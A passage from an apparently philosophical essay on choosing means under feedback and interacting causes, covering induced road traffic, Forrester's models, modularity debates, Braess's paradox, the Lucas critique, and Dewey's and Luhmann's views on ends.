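It is uncertain whether people can learn to do better. Many teachers recommend training in system dynamics, the modelling of stocks, flows and loops, but Sterman wrote in *Does Formal System Dynamics Training Improve People's Understanding of Accumulation?* that there was scant evidence that it helps. Practice alone works slowly. When Cronin and his colleagues told undergraduates which of their answers were wrong, about 80 per cent had each stock question right by the sixth attempt, up from about 15 per cent on the first. The rest did not find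 the answers within the hour. Some of the improvement may have come from guessing, since each answer was a particular minute and participants could rule out minutes one at a time.

Experience helps a beer-game player even less. She sees that her costs are high, but not that her own orders raised them. If she blames the customers, she will practise the wrong skill.

### New roads and the traffic they attract

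Outside the laboratory, Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, studied interstate highways in 228 American metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003. They estimated the elasticity of traffic with respect to road space, which is roughly the percentage by which traffic grows when total lane length grows by 1 per cent.

An elasticity of 1 means that traffic grows in proportion to road space. Suppose a city has 1,000 kilometres of highway lanes that carry 10 million vehicle-kilometres a day, or 10,000 for each kilometre of lane. It then adds 100 kilometres of lanes. With an elasticity of 1, traffic rises to 11 million vehicle-kilometres a day and the lanes are as busy as before. With an elasticity of 0.5, traffic rises to about 10.5 million and the lanes are nearly 5 per cent less busy.

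Comparing cities at a single date can't settle the matter, because governments may build roads where they expect traffic to grow. This is the same difficulty that the doctor had with the hospital records, where the patients on large doses had been healthier to begin with. Duranton and Turner therefore approached the question in several ways:

- A plain comparison between cities gave an elasticity of about 1.24.
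- Allowing for population and geography reduced it to 0.86.
- Comparing changes within the same city over time gave a figure close to 1.
- They also predicted each city's highways from old maps of explorers' routes, railways and a highway plan of 1947. Those maps influenced where the highways went, but their makers weren't responding to recent traffic.

They concluded that traffic on interstate highways grows in proportion to lane length, an elasticity of 1, and probably a little more slowly on other major roads. Earlier studies, mostly of single states or small groups of them, had generally found elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. Later work supports the higher figure. City Observatory's *The Fundamental, Global Law of Road Congestion* reports that researchers in Barcelona found an elasticity of about 1 for 545 European cities, and that Hsu and Zhang found nearly the same for Japan.

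The extra traffic in America came from residents who drove more, from lorries and other commercial vehicles, and from people who moved to the area. Little of it came from other roads. Duranton and Turner also found no evidence that public transport affects the amount of driving, presumably because other drivers take the place of anyone who switches to the bus.

This finding counts against two of the council's four measures, and means-end reasoning needs this kind of information. The elasticity already includes the loop, so the council can use it without modelling how each driver responds. Charging drivers who enter the centre looks more promising, since anyone who returns because journeys are quicker also has to pay. The new lane may still be a good means to a different end, because it lets more people and goods travel even if each journey takes as long as before.

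The figure is an average over whole metropolitan areas, mostly over ten-year periods, so it is a poor guide to the effect of one lane or to the first year after it opens. A council that measured journey times after a few months might see a real improvement and order another lane.

### Forrester and the intuitive remedy

The engineer Jay Forrester thought that this happens with social policy in general. *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (Forrester, 1971) describes his visits to troubled companies, where people understood their own surroundings well and could explain sensibly what they were doing. When he combined their policies in a computer model, he often found that the policies were causing the trouble. The managers usually blamed outside forces and redoubled their efforts, much as the beer-game players did.

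Forrester gives three reasons why intuition misleads people in systems with delayed effects and feedback. People look for a cause close to the symptom, as they would for a burn from a hot stove, but the real cause may lie years back in another part of the system. They tend to make changes in the wrong direction at the few points where a small change has large effects. Policies that help in the short run often do harm in the long run.

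Forrester's main example is housing. In his model of a city, cheap housing attracts poor people until there are too few jobs for them, and it occupies land that employers could have used. The area gets poorer, and the council responds by building more cheap housing. He recommended demolishing some of the ageing housing and giving the land to businesses.

The argument has the same structure as the one about roads, but the evidence for it is weaker. Duranton and Turner measured how much traffic new lanes attract, but Forrester assumed that people keep moving in until an area is no more attractive than anywhere else. He also didn't estimate his models statistically from past data. If most poor families stay near their relatives and friends, cheap housing could leave them better housed.

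In the basic run of Forrester's world model, falling quality of life stops the growth of the world's population by 2020. The population was still growing then, and it passed eight billion in 2022. Forrester called the model a beginning and varied its assumptions widely, so one wrong result doesn't refute his approach. But it is a reason not to demolish homes based on such a model alone.

### Where the better model comes from

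The experiments support one important claim made by critics of linear thinking, that intelligent people treat cause and effect as a one-way chain when they ought to account for feedback. They do this even when money or an hour of their time depends on the answer. But the experiments do not show that choosing means by their expected effects is a mistake. Sterman found his benchmark by working out what each version of the rule would cost and picking the cheapest. This is also means-end reasoning, with the same end as the players' reasoning, and it did better because it used a better model of the game.

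A critic can reply that Sterman had this model because somebody had designed the game. A council doesn't have the equations of its city, and companies in a real market can't turn over cards at the end to see what the customers wanted, as the game's players can. If people can succeed only with a model that they never have, it helps them little that they could have used it to work out what to do.

Forrester answers that everybody already uses a model, even if it is only a vague mental one: "The question is only a choice among alternative models." He is right that a council has to rely on some picture of how its city works. But an explicit model isn't necessarily more accurate than a mental one, and people may trust it more than they should because it is precise.

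An agent often needs very little of the model, though the critic's reply also assumes that she needs all of it. The factory manager who stabilized her supply chain had no equations and only had to remember what she had ordered. The council can use an elasticity estimated from several hundred cities without knowing why any individual driver chose to drive. Both depend on past patterns continuing. Beer has to keep arriving some weeks after people order it, and drivers in the council's city have to behave roughly like drivers in the cities already studied. The critic's reply is strongest where there are no earlier cases, as with Forrester's model of the world. An agent may then have to look for a policy that does tolerably well under several models.

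Small corrections can also make up for some ignorance of the delay. The caretaker who corrects a fifth of the gap each morning doesn't need to know exactly how old her reading is. Her tank will settle with any delay of up to seven days, but with a delay of eight days its swings will grow.

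## Choosing means when causes interact and the system responds

The caretaker can predict what adding ten centimetres of water will do to her tank because nothing else in the tank changes the effect. In many other systems, the effect of one change depends on the state of something else.

Suppose a cell needs a certain enzyme and either of two genes, A and B, can supply it. If a geneticist removes A, the cell lives, because B still supplies the enzyme. If she removes only B, it lives because of A. If she removes both, it dies. Let a and b be 1 when the gene is present and 0 when it is missing. Survival is then

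y = a + b − ab

Because of the product term, the two causes are not separable, and "the effect of gene A" has no single value. Removing A makes no difference to a cell that has B but kills a cell that lacks B. An average effect doesn't help much either, because it depends on how many cells lack B. Removing A kills 1 per cent of cells in a population where 1 per cent lack B, but all the cells in a strain without B.

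This interaction is repeatable, like the one between the two blood-pressure drugs, and doctors exploit such interactions. Some breast and ovarian cancers have lost one way of repairing DNA through a mutation in a BRCA gene. Drugs called PARP inhibitors interfere with another. This kills many of the tumour cells but is much less harmful to healthy cells, which can still repair DNA the first way.

### Regular causes in nonlinear systems

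The biologist Andreas Wagner is more pessimistic about interactions. A regular cause has the same effect whenever it recurs, so scientists can use it for prediction, whereas a singular cause, like the invention of the steam engine, happens only once. In *Causality in Complex Systems* (1999), Wagner argues that regular causes make sense only where variables interact linearly. Scientists seldom control all the variables that matter, and may not even know them. They can safely ignore the uncontrolled variables only if the effect they are studying doesn't depend on them.

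In a linear system it doesn't. Each variable changes at a rate

dxᵢ/dt = λᵢ₁x₁ + λᵢ₂x₂ + … + λᵢₙxₙ

so raising x₁ by 2 always adds 2λᵢ₁ to this rate, whatever the other variables are. Wagner contrasts this with a nonlinear oscillator:

dx₁/dt = x₁(1 − r)(r − 2) − x₂
dx₂/dt = x₂(1 − r)(r − 2) + x₁

Here r = √(x₁² + x₂²) is the distance from the centre. If r starts below 1, the system spirals in and comes to rest, but if r starts above 1, the system ends up circling for ever at a distance of 2. The effect of raising x₁ from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore depends on x₂. When x₂ is 0, r rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the system still comes to rest. When x₂ is 0.6, r rises from 0.78 to 1.08, so the system circles for ever instead of coming to rest.

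So one has to know x₂ to predict what a change in x₁ will do. Because x₁ and x₂ together are the complete state of the system, Wagner concludes that only singular causes are left. But a complete state can recur, so this doesn't follow. "If x₂ is 0.6, raising x₁ from 0.5 to 0.9 starts a lasting oscillation" is true every time. Wagner treats the oscillator as unrepeatable when he has shown only that it isn't separable.

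Wagner's argument is more worrying for systems with many variables. If twenty genes interact, the effect of each could differ across more than half a million combinations of the other nineteen, more than any laboratory will test. Wagner cites a study that linked schizophrenia to markers on chromosome 5, which other researchers could not reproduce in a different family. Differences in genetic background are one possible reason. A council that copies another city's road charge takes a similar risk, since the charge may have worked only because that city had good trains.

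As Boone explains in *Robustness and Modularity*, interventionists hold that X causes Y if changing X would change Y while the other relevant conditions stay fixed. Their answer to Wagner is that this relation only has to hold over some range of conditions. The spring in a snap mousetrap is a cause of the hammer's movement, even though the trap fails if the spring is too strong for the catch. In the same way, gene A is a cause of survival in cells that lack B.

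An agent can plan with effects that depend on the background if she knows the background, or at least how common each background is. A doctor who can test a tumour for the mutation knows whether a PARP inhibitor is a promising drug for it. If she can't test, she has to average the drug's effect over patients with and without the mutation, as with the robust and the frail. The review *Genetic causation in complex regulatory systems* makes a similarly limited claim for genes. It questions whether they are privileged causes of an organism's traits but accepts that they make a specific difference to how cells regulate gene expression.

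### Modularity

Interventionists usually also require modularity, which means that it is possible to change one causal relation in a system while leaving the others intact. In the mousetrap, the positions of the catch and the holding bar determine where the hammer starts. The hammer's starting position and the strength of the spring determine how hard it strikes. If someone pulls the hammer back by hand, the catch no longer determines where it starts, but its starting position and the spring's strength still determine how hard it strikes.

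Modularity, unlike separability, depends on whether a rule stays the same after an intervention. The two genes are not separable, but they are modular because removing A doesn't change the rule y = a + b − ab. An agent who calculates with Pearl's do-notation relies on modularity, since she replaces one relation with her own act and assumes that the others stay the same.

In *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition* (1999), Daniel Hausman and James Woodward use modularity to defend the causal Markov condition, which many statistical methods for finding causes depend on. The condition is that once we know a variable's direct causes, the only other variables that give us more information about it are its effects. Hausman and Woodward hold that this condition is implicit in the idea that people can use causes to manipulate effects, so anyone who gives up the condition must also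 give up that idea.

Steel (2006), in *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition*, argues that the proof is invalid as it stands and that its intended conclusion is weaker than the causal Markov condition. Cartwright (2007), in *From metaphysics to method*, objects that the proof's premise is that a relation which passes a certain test is causal, not that people can use every cause to manipulate its effects. Hausman and Woodward had already conceded some gaps to Cartwright and rebuilt the argument in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004).

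Nancy Cartwright's counterexamples are easier to judge than the proof. Cartwright (2001), *Modularity*, describes a toaster in which one lever both lifts the rack and breaks the electrical circuit. Bolts fix the rack to the lever, so nothing can move the rack alone while the toaster stays intact. Yet the lever plainly causes the rack to move. She adds that if causation required modularity, nobody could build a bomb that nobody could defuse, or seal a mechanism so well that nobody could reach one part without disturbing the others.

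Hausman answers that each effect has some cause of its own, even if it is only a helping factor such as the bolts. Cartwright replies that the bolts are part of the toaster's design, and that they explain why its parts obey these causal laws but are not among the causes at work when it makes toast. She seems right that modularity is not part of what "cause" means. Her cases also have nothing to do with complexity, since she restricts the argument to linear, deterministic systems.

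An agent can choose means without modularity, too. Cartwright's example is the placebo effect. Taking a pill puts a drug into the patient's body, but it may also make her feel cared for, which can help her recover. Suppose 30 per cent of patients recover untreated, 45 per cent recover with a dummy pill and 60 per cent with the real one. A pharmacologist who wants to know what the drug itself adds can subtract 45 from 60 and get 15 percentage points. A doctor choosing between this pill and no treatment needs only the total effect of 30 points. In general, an agent needs to know the total effect of her act, and she can often learn this without being able to change each causal route separately.

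### Networks that reorganise

The philosopher Sandra Mitchell bases her case against modularity on experiments in which geneticists "knock out" a gene, usually in mice, and look for changes in the animal. By her figures, up to 30 per cent of knockouts have little or no visible effect, though other estimates are between 10 and 15 per cent. Sometimes a spare copy of the gene takes over, as B does for A. But the animal may be normal even when geneticists remove every copy, and Mitchell thinks the best explanation is that the remaining genes have changed how they interact. In that case, intervening on one relation has altered others, and she concludes that biologists need new concepts of causation and new methods.

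Boone replies that some of these mice may not be normal. The German Mouse Clinic examined more than 80 lines of knockout mice and found previously unknown abnormalities in 95 per cent of them. In another case, researchers had checked the appearance, growth, behaviour and many other traits of mice that lacked a certain receptor, and had found nothing abnormal. They then made the mice swim for three minutes in a stress test. The mice stayed wet for unusually long because their coats held nearly twice as much water as normal, which turned out to be the sign of a defective gland. If the researchers had concluded that the network had reorganised, they would probably have stopped looking for abnormalities.

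Some networks do compensate, though, and Boone thinks feedback usually explains how. A spider that has lost a leg walks badly at first, then learns new movements for the remaining legs. Purkinje cells, large nerve cells in the cerebellum, fire in bursts that depend on a sodium current, but Swensen and Bean found in 2005 that the bursts continued when they reduced this current. When they reduced it with a toxin, the electrical signal changed shape at once, which roughly halved the opposing potassium current. In mice that lacked the gene for one type of sodium channel, the cells had instead increased their calcium current, which takes much longer.

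Boone argues that modularity survives because these adjustments are effects of the intervention, and a complete causal diagram would include them. This makes modularity hard to refute, since a defender can treat any apparent failure as evidence of a missing arrow. Assuming modularity is still useful in research, because it leads biologists to look for that arrow. The two sodium experiments are especially relevant to choosing means. Both reduced the same current, but the cell compensated differently depending on how long the reduction had lasted. An hour-long trial may therefore be a poor guide to the effects of a treatment that lasts for years.

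### Acting on a system that has settled

Feedback causes a less obvious problem when people study a system only after it has stopped changing. *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (Blom, van Diepen and Mooij, 2020) analyses a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. Deeper water raises the pressure at the drain, which makes the water leave faster. The depth stops changing when water leaves as fast as it enters.

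In simplified units, the pressure is the depth times the strength of gravity, and the outflow is the pressure times the size of the drain. The tap supplies 10 litres a minute, and gravity and drain size both start at 1. The table shows the values once the water level has settled.

| Change | Outflow through the drain | Pressure | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A drain twice as large | 10 | 5 | 5 |
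| Gravity twice as strong | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| A hose that removes water to keep the depth at 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Someone who fits a larger drain to a tub to get more water through it will be disappointed. The outflow rises briefly to 20 litres a minute, but the water level falls until the outflow is back to 10. The council is disappointed with its new lane for a similar reason.

The interventions in the last three rows all bring the depth to 5, but they affect pressure and outflow differently. "Set the depth to 5" therefore doesn't describe a single intervention, and an agent who wants to know the consequences has to specify how she would set the depth.

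A causal diagram of the settled tub makes this easy to miss. While the tub is filling, depth determines pressure and pressure determines outflow. Once it settles, the equations suggest the reverse order: the tap fixes the outflow, the outflow and the drain fix the pressure, and the pressure and gravity fix the depth. The hose shows that an analyst can't hold the depth at any level she likes without affecting the rest, but she might conclude that she can because depth is now at the end of the chain.

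Denver Dash identified this problem in 2003. *Learning Why Things Change* (2012) reports his result that changing the diagram of a settled system can give a different answer from changing the moving system and letting it settle again. The two answers agree for a variable that regulates itself, meaning its own value appears directly in the equation for its rate of change. The temperature of the room with the thermostat is such a variable, but the depth of the tub is not, because its rate of change depends only on inflow and outflow. When a variable with feedback does not regulate itself, some intervention will always make the two answers differ. *Long-term causal effects via behavioral game theory* (2015) still described causal inference in settled systems as an open area without a well-established method.

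Later work has overcome much of this difficulty. One approach is to keep track of which equation governs which variable. According to *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (2014), if the system is stable both before and after the intervention, one can replace the equation for the chosen variable's settled state with the value one intends to impose. For the hose, this means replacing "inflow equals outflow" with "depth equals 5", which gives the last row of the table. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) describes a class of models in which intervening before or after the system settles gives the same result.

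Blom and colleagues instead draw a diagram that contains the equations as well as the variables, using a procedure that Herbert Simon published in 1953. One can use the diagram to tell which changes can affect which variables without solving the equations. For example, it shows that moving the tub to the moon would change the depth but not the pressure or the outflow.

These methods mostly assume that the system can settle into exactly one state, both before and after the change. Loops can violate this assumption. *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016) shows that a model with loops may have several solutions or none, and that an intervention can turn a model with a unique solution into one without. In the bus example, the total loss of 200 passengers was the solution to L = 100 + 0.5L. If a new manager cuts the service harder, so that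 every passenger lost drives away another, the equation becomes L = 100 + L, which has no solution, and the losses continue until no passengers are left. *Beyond Structural Causal Models* (2018) offers a more general kind of model, but it is guaranteed to capture the effects of interventions on a settled system only if the system has a unique solution under each intervention.

### Parts that interact weakly

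All of these methods need a list of the variables that matter, which in a city could be endless. Simon gave the main reason to think a short list is often enough. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he argued that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that they consist of parts whose members interact strongly with one another but only weakly with those of other parts. In the short run, each part behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, the other parts affect it, but only through their overall condition.

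Simon gives the example of a building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If the temperature varies at first, the cubicles within a room soon reach the same temperature, while the rooms take much longer to even out. Someone who wants to know how warm her cubicle will be in ten minutes can ignore the rest of the building. To predict its temperature tomorrow, she needs the average temperature of each room, but not the temperature of each cubicle.

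Simon also argued that such systems should be common. In his example, two watchmakers make watches with 1,000 parts, and whenever a customer interrupts them, the piece they are working on falls apart. One builds stable units of ten parts and then combines these, while the other adds all 1,000 parts in a single run. If there is a 1 per cent chance of an interruption each time they add a part, the first watchmaker completes about nine out of ten units she starts, while the second completes about four watches in 100,000 attempts. Evolution and human builders should therefore tend to produce systems made of stable parts. This argument shows that the parts can hold together on their own, but it does not show that they will interact weakly once they belong to a whole.

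Wagner grants that his problem is smaller when interactions are local. In a ring of switches where each responds only to its two neighbours, predicting one switch's effect on the next requires checking just one other switch, but it may require checking all the others in a network where every switch responds to every other. Many real systems lie between these extremes. William Wimsatt objected to Simon in 1972 that the parts of complex systems, especially living ones, typically interact too much for this kind of division.

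Near-decomposability also depends on conditions that can change. In ordinary times, a bank can assess most of its loans without asking how other banks are doing. In 2008 many banks had to sell similar assets at once, which lowered prices and weakened the banks that still held those assets, so institutions that had seemed almost independent got into trouble together. An agent who relies on Simon's short run also has to make sure her end lies within it. The council can retime the lights in one district and judge the result after a fortnight without considering house prices, but it has to consider them when it plans a railway.

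### When people respond to the plan

Unlike cells, people can read the plans made for them and respond. The sociologist Robert Merton pointed out in 1936 that a public prediction about society can change what happens and so make itself false. He cited Marx's prediction that wealth would become more concentrated and workers poorer. It encouraged workers to organise, and their unions helped to prevent the outcome. Merton later made famous the opposite case, the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a false rumour that a bank is failing leads depositors to withdraw their money until it fails.

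A public forecast can still be correct when people react to it in these ways. Suppose 900 drivers would take the north road without a forecast, and one of them stays away for every two cars forecast on the radio. If the forecast is 900 cars, only 450 will come. If it is 600, then 300 drivers will stay away and exactly 600 will come. Simon showed in 1954, as did Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, that such a forecast exists under fairly mild conditions, chiefly that people's reactions change smoothly with the forecast. To find it, the forecaster has to know how people will react, which is often the hardest thing to find out.

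In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made a related argument about the models that governments used to choose economic policies. Economists had fitted these models to past behaviour, but people had behaved as they did partly because of the policies then in force. A new policy changes what people expect, so it may also change the relations that the models' forecasts depend on.

A small model shows how this can mislead a government. Let unemployment, in per cent, be

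u = 6 − (inflation − expected inflation)

In a hypothetical country, inflation has varied around 2 per cent for years, and people have expected 2 per cent. Unemployment was 5 per cent in years when inflation was 3 per cent, and 7 per cent when it was 1 per cent. An economist who fits a line to these records will advise the government that inflation of 4 per cent would reduce unemployment to 4 per cent. This may work for a year or two, but once people expect 4 per cent inflation, unemployment returns to 6 per cent and the country is left with higher inflation. This is similar to Goodhart's law, which holds that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control.

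The Lucas critique is a serious objection to assuming that past cases will repeat, but Lucas didn't conclude that governments should stop predicting the effects of their policies. He wanted models built on things that a change of policy wouldn't affect, such as people's preferences and the available technology. In the small model, the line fitted to the records fails when policy changes, but the equation that includes expectations still holds. Economists may not find relations that are stable enough in practice, because preferences can also change and a model of how people form expectations may introduce new errors.

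The critique is less damaging when the evidence comes from the kind of change an agent is considering, as Duranton and Turner's elasticity does. Their estimate would be a weaker guide if the council introduced a road charge along with its new lane, since few of the cities they studied had one.

### A shortcut that makes every journey longer

An agent can sometimes predict precisely how people's responses will defeat the purpose of a plan. The mathematician Dietrich Braess published the classic example in 1968. In a common version, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End every morning through either A or B.

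| Road | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Start to A | number of cars ÷ 100 |
| A to End | 45 |
| Start to B | 45 |
| B to End | number of cars ÷ 100 |

When 2,000 drivers take each route, both routes take 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. The council now opens a free shortcut from A to B that takes no time. The first driver to try it goes from Start to A in 20 minutes, crosses to B and reaches End 20 minutes later, saving 25 minutes. A council that assumed everyone else would keep to their old routes would consider the shortcut a success.

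But other drivers can do the same. The road from Start to A takes at most 40 minutes, even with all 4,000 cars on it, so it is always quicker than the 45-minute road from Start to B. For the same reason, every driver who reaches A saves time by crossing to B instead of going straight on. All 4,000 end up on the same route, which takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver can save time by going back to an old route, because that would take 85 minutes. If they all ignored the shortcut, each trip would take 65 minutes.

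Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, predicts this outcome. The drivers are in a Nash equilibrium, in which no one can do better by changing only their own choice. The prediction assumes that they know the journey times and care only about arriving quickly. Amnon Rapoport and colleagues tested the paradox in 2009 with paid players on simulated road networks, and it persisted as the players gained experience.

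The council can use the same reasoning to choose a better measure. It could close the shortcut, or charge a toll that drivers consider as bad as 25 extra minutes. With the toll, no driver would gain by taking the shortcut while traffic is evenly split between the old routes, so journeys could stay at 65 minutes without anyone paying.

Game theory is less useful when a game has several equilibria, because it may not predict which one people will reach. Drivers, for example, could settle on keeping left or keeping right. It can also mislead a planner who overlooks one of people's options. In 1989 Mexico City banned most private cars from the roads on one weekday each, based on the last digit of their number plates. The economist Lucas Davis found in 2008 that the air had not become cleaner and that the number of cars in the city had increased. A planner who assumed that each household could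 only drive its car or leave it at home would have expected less traffic, but many households apparently bought another car with a different plate.

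## Ends that change while they are pursued

A better forecast of how households would respond might have saved Mexico City from its driving ban, but it wouldn't have helped a city that had chosen the wrong goal. Pragmatist philosophers think planners often choose the wrong goal because they settle their ends before they know much about the means, and then don't reconsider them. They would say that the council went wrong when it accepted "shorter journeys" as its goal, and that knowing more about traffic won't correct that mistake.

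### The linear model of planning

Dorstewitz (2008), in *Reconstructing Rationality*, a doctoral thesis on urban planning, calls the procedure that pragmatists reject "linear instrumental rationality". It has four stages:

1. Settle the final purposes and values.
2. Survey the resources, and collect the evidence, rules and measures of performance that will guide the choice.
3. Decide.
4. Carry out the decision.

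The planner has to finish each stage before she can sensibly begin the next. "Linear" describes the order in which she deliberates, as it did with the West Point graduates. Planning theorists divide the stages in different ways. John Friedmann's version has seven, and in the last, planners assess the actual results in light of the new situation. So a planner can learn from experience even in the standard model, but only after she has carried out the plan.

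Management and policy scholars had criticized every part of this procedure long before Dorstewitz. Russell Ackoff argued in 1979 that managers seldom face separate problems. He said they face "messes" of changing problems that affect one another, and that it takes analysis to extract a single problem from a mess. Peter Checkland found in his own work that people often disagreed about the objective. For example, the council may hear complaints about traffic from commuters who lose time, parents who worry about the crossings, and shopkeepers who can't get deliveries. It could define the problem as how to shorten journeys, but faster cars would make the crossings more dangerous.

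The moment of decision can also be hard to find. Carol Weiss compared a policy to a pearl that grows in an oyster layer by layer, so that people may still be debating an idea when it has already become the plan. Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen went further with their 1972 "garbage can" model, arguing that organisations produce problems and solutions separately and that the two meet largely by chance.

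Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky argued that plans are rarely carried out as written when many agencies have to agree. Suppose a bus scheme needs 30 agreements, each 95 per cent likely. If the agreements are independent and any refusal ends the scheme, its chance of success is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 per cent. In practice a refusal usually leads to bargaining, which improves the odds but changes the plan. Michael Lipsky added that officials who deal with the public often know enough to make good design decisions themselves.

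Most of these criticisms describe how planning does happen, and a defender of the model can reply that the model describes how planning ought to happen. Similarly, many people never go for health checks, but that doesn't mean they shouldn't. Dorstewitz answers that planning does not readily follow the linear order even when people try to impose it. A norm should also suit the people who have to follow it. He mentions a German programme in which doctors check male professionals for skin and prostate cancer at work, instead of relying on them to make appointments.

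The answer is a good reason to change the procedure, but the German programme is also a good example of instrumental reasoning. It has the same end as an ordinary invitation to a check-up, and it is a better means if more men get examined. The effectiveness version of the principle ranks acts but does not prescribe the order in which people think about them. If a planner starts from an empty plot of land and asks what it would be good for, she complies with the principle even though she breaks the linear model.

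### Dewey's ends-in-view

The American pragmatist John Dewey had a more basic objection, about what an end is. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), he argued that ends are consequences people foresee and use to direct what they are already doing. People threw things before they had targets. They noticed where the things landed, liked some of the results, and then set up targets to make throwing more interesting. Dewey calls such an end an "end-in-view". It is a tool for acting now, as the stars are for a sailor who steers by them without trying to reach them.

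Dewey distinguishes an end from a wish. People could dream of flying, but flying became an aim only when they studied how birds, which are heavier than air, stay up. On this view, we don't fully know what our end is until we know how we could reach it.

We should therefore hold ends provisionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* explains that Dewey treats a judgement that something is worth having as a hypothesis, which we test by acting on it and seeing whether we value the results. In one of its examples, a woman walking to a lake comes to a deep ditch. She could cross it on a log that is narrow at one end, but she has poor balance. After thinking about how she would get across, she decides the lake no longer seems worth the trouble. Dewey thinks it would have been irrational to treat the lake as a fixed end before she knew what reaching it would involve.

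The same advice follows from the principle of instrumental rationality. Suppose she assigns a value of 10 to reaching the lake, −100 to a fall, and 0 to staying on her side. If her chance of falling is one in five, crossing has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so she should turn back. With a wider log and a chance of one in fifty, the expected value is 7.8, so she should cross. Her intention changes with the log, but she values the lake and an unbroken leg the same in both cases. Turning back also satisfies the coherence version of the principle, because on the wide-scope reading she may give up the end instead of taking the means.

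The Encyclopedia raises a similar objection, that she gives up the lake only because she already cares about not getting hurt. Dewey accepts that deliberation always relies on some values the person isn't questioning at the time. He answers that she can question each of them on another occasion, as a carpenter can replace any board in a floor while standing on the others. An instrumentalist can agree, because the principle requires her values to stay fixed only while she makes a choice, and they can be different next year.

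Dewey also claims that deliberation creates the weights people give to their values. In the Encyclopedia's example, a man who usually buys cheap, durable suits needs one for job interviews and decides that style matters more this time. But his wish for the job explains the change well enough, since a stylish suit is a better means of getting it.

The instrumentalist faces a harder case when the choice changes what the man values for its own sake. He may expect that after a year in the new job he will love fine clothes and despise his old suits. Should he judge the suit by his present taste or his future taste? The expected utility formula uses the value of each outcome to the agent, but it doesn't specify whether this means the agent today or the agent next year. It works with either set of values, and neither the formula nor any amount of knowledge about means can determine which set he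 should use. Dewey has found a real gap, although filling it would add to the principle rather than overturn it.

### Good and bad revisions

If ends are open to revision, people need some way to tell a good revision from a bad one. Suppose the council promises an average journey of 30 minutes, finds this too difficult, and changes its target to 40 minutes, which it already meets. This adjusts the end to the means without shortening journeys.

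Dewey could object that a revised end should resolve the trouble that started the deliberation, and that the drivers are still stuck in traffic. This seems right, but it means judging the new target by an older concern, the time that drivers lose, which has to stay fixed for the test to work. Dewey's most general standard, growth, wouldn't help the council choose between 30 minutes and 40 either. He wrote that "growth" is the only moral end, and Dorstewitz explains that it isn't a further purpose behind the others, since Dewey defines it through the ability to adapt and coordinate one's activities.

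Revising ends also costs money. The Scottish Parliament building opened in October 2004 at a cost of about £430 million, nearly eight times its 1998 budget of £55 million. Its size grew by 47 per cent during the project, and by one account the architects issued around 18,000 orders for design changes. Dorstewitz argues that this does not count against Dewey, because the people in charge kept changing the design with too little attention to the means. Officials also wrongly refused to compromise on speed or quality, so only the cost could change.

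Both points are fair, but they make the theory hard to test, because whenever a revision turns out badly, someone can say that people revised the wrong thing or did so for the wrong reasons. Dorstewitz accepts that some ends have to stay fixed. The parts of a suspension bridge come from many suppliers and won't fit together unless the design stays the same. How long to leave an end open is therefore partly an instrumental question. A council can change a bus route at short notice, but by the time the steel for a bridge arrives, a new design may cost more than it is worth.

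Dewey is harshest on people who pick one consequence they like and ignore the rest. He compares them to someone who holds a finger close to his eye and concludes that it is larger than the mountain it hides. The expected utility version of the principle avoids this criticism because it counts every outcome, welcome or not, but no organisation can examine every outcome of its actions.

### Purposes as blinkers

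The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann based his theory of purposes on this limitation. In *Zweckbegriff und Systemrationalität* (roughly, "The Concept of Purpose and System Rationality"), Luhmann (1968) held that a purpose determines which few of an act's countless effects matter, so that an organisation can ignore the rest. A traffic department whose purpose is to shorten journeys has to measure travel times, but it can leave traffic noise outside the hospital to others.

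In *Strategy is Structure*, Kühl (2023) explains the theory with Luhmann's comparison of goals to a horse's blinkers. A horse can see almost all the way round, and blinkers stop it from being distracted. A company that decides to become one of the world's three largest makers of farm vehicles knows which competitors to study and can ignore the rest. A fixed goal also encourages people to search widely for means, though within limits. Kühl doubts, for example, that a manufacturer of hydroelectric plants may use bribery to enter the Greek or Turkish market.

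Large organisations use chains of such goals. In one of Kühl's examples, a company that wants to reduce its costs decides to cut the share of products it rejects from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The executives see this as a means, but the production manager receives it as her goal. If she reaches it by running the machines at half speed, costs may well go up, but her instructions don't require her to consider that. Dewey objected to such arrangements on moral grounds. In *Aims in Education*, a chapter of *Democracy and Education*, he wrote that people whose aims come from outside are serving the ends of others.

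As Dorschel and Kettner summarise him in *Systemrationalität?*, Luhmann drew the more radical conclusion that the rationality of a whole system is its capacity to reduce complexity, and that we can't assess it by asking whether means fit ends. He also thought that purposes help organisations maintain themselves, and denied that organisations exist to serve their purposes. Kühl adds that organisations often look for ends that suit the means they already have. For example, a roads department with engineers, diggers and a budget will probably look for roads to widen.

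If that is true of the council's roads department, the council should distrust the department's advice. But it can still ask which measure would shorten journeys, and the answer doesn't depend on why the department exists. Luhmann's theory is about what purposes do for organisations, and the principle of instrumental rationality is about what someone with a purpose should do, so both can be true.

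The capacity to reduce complexity is too weak a standard of rationality. A council that considered only the colour of its buses would reduce complexity enormously. Luhmann could reply that the reduction must also help the system survive, but a public body can survive for decades while doing its job badly. It matters more which effects an organisation can safely ignore. Simon's idea of near-decomposability partly explains this, because ignoring effects on other parts of a system is fairly safe where the parts interact weakly. The traffic department can retime the lights without consulting the schools, but a charge for driving across the city might change which schools parents choose.

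### When the goal misleads the search

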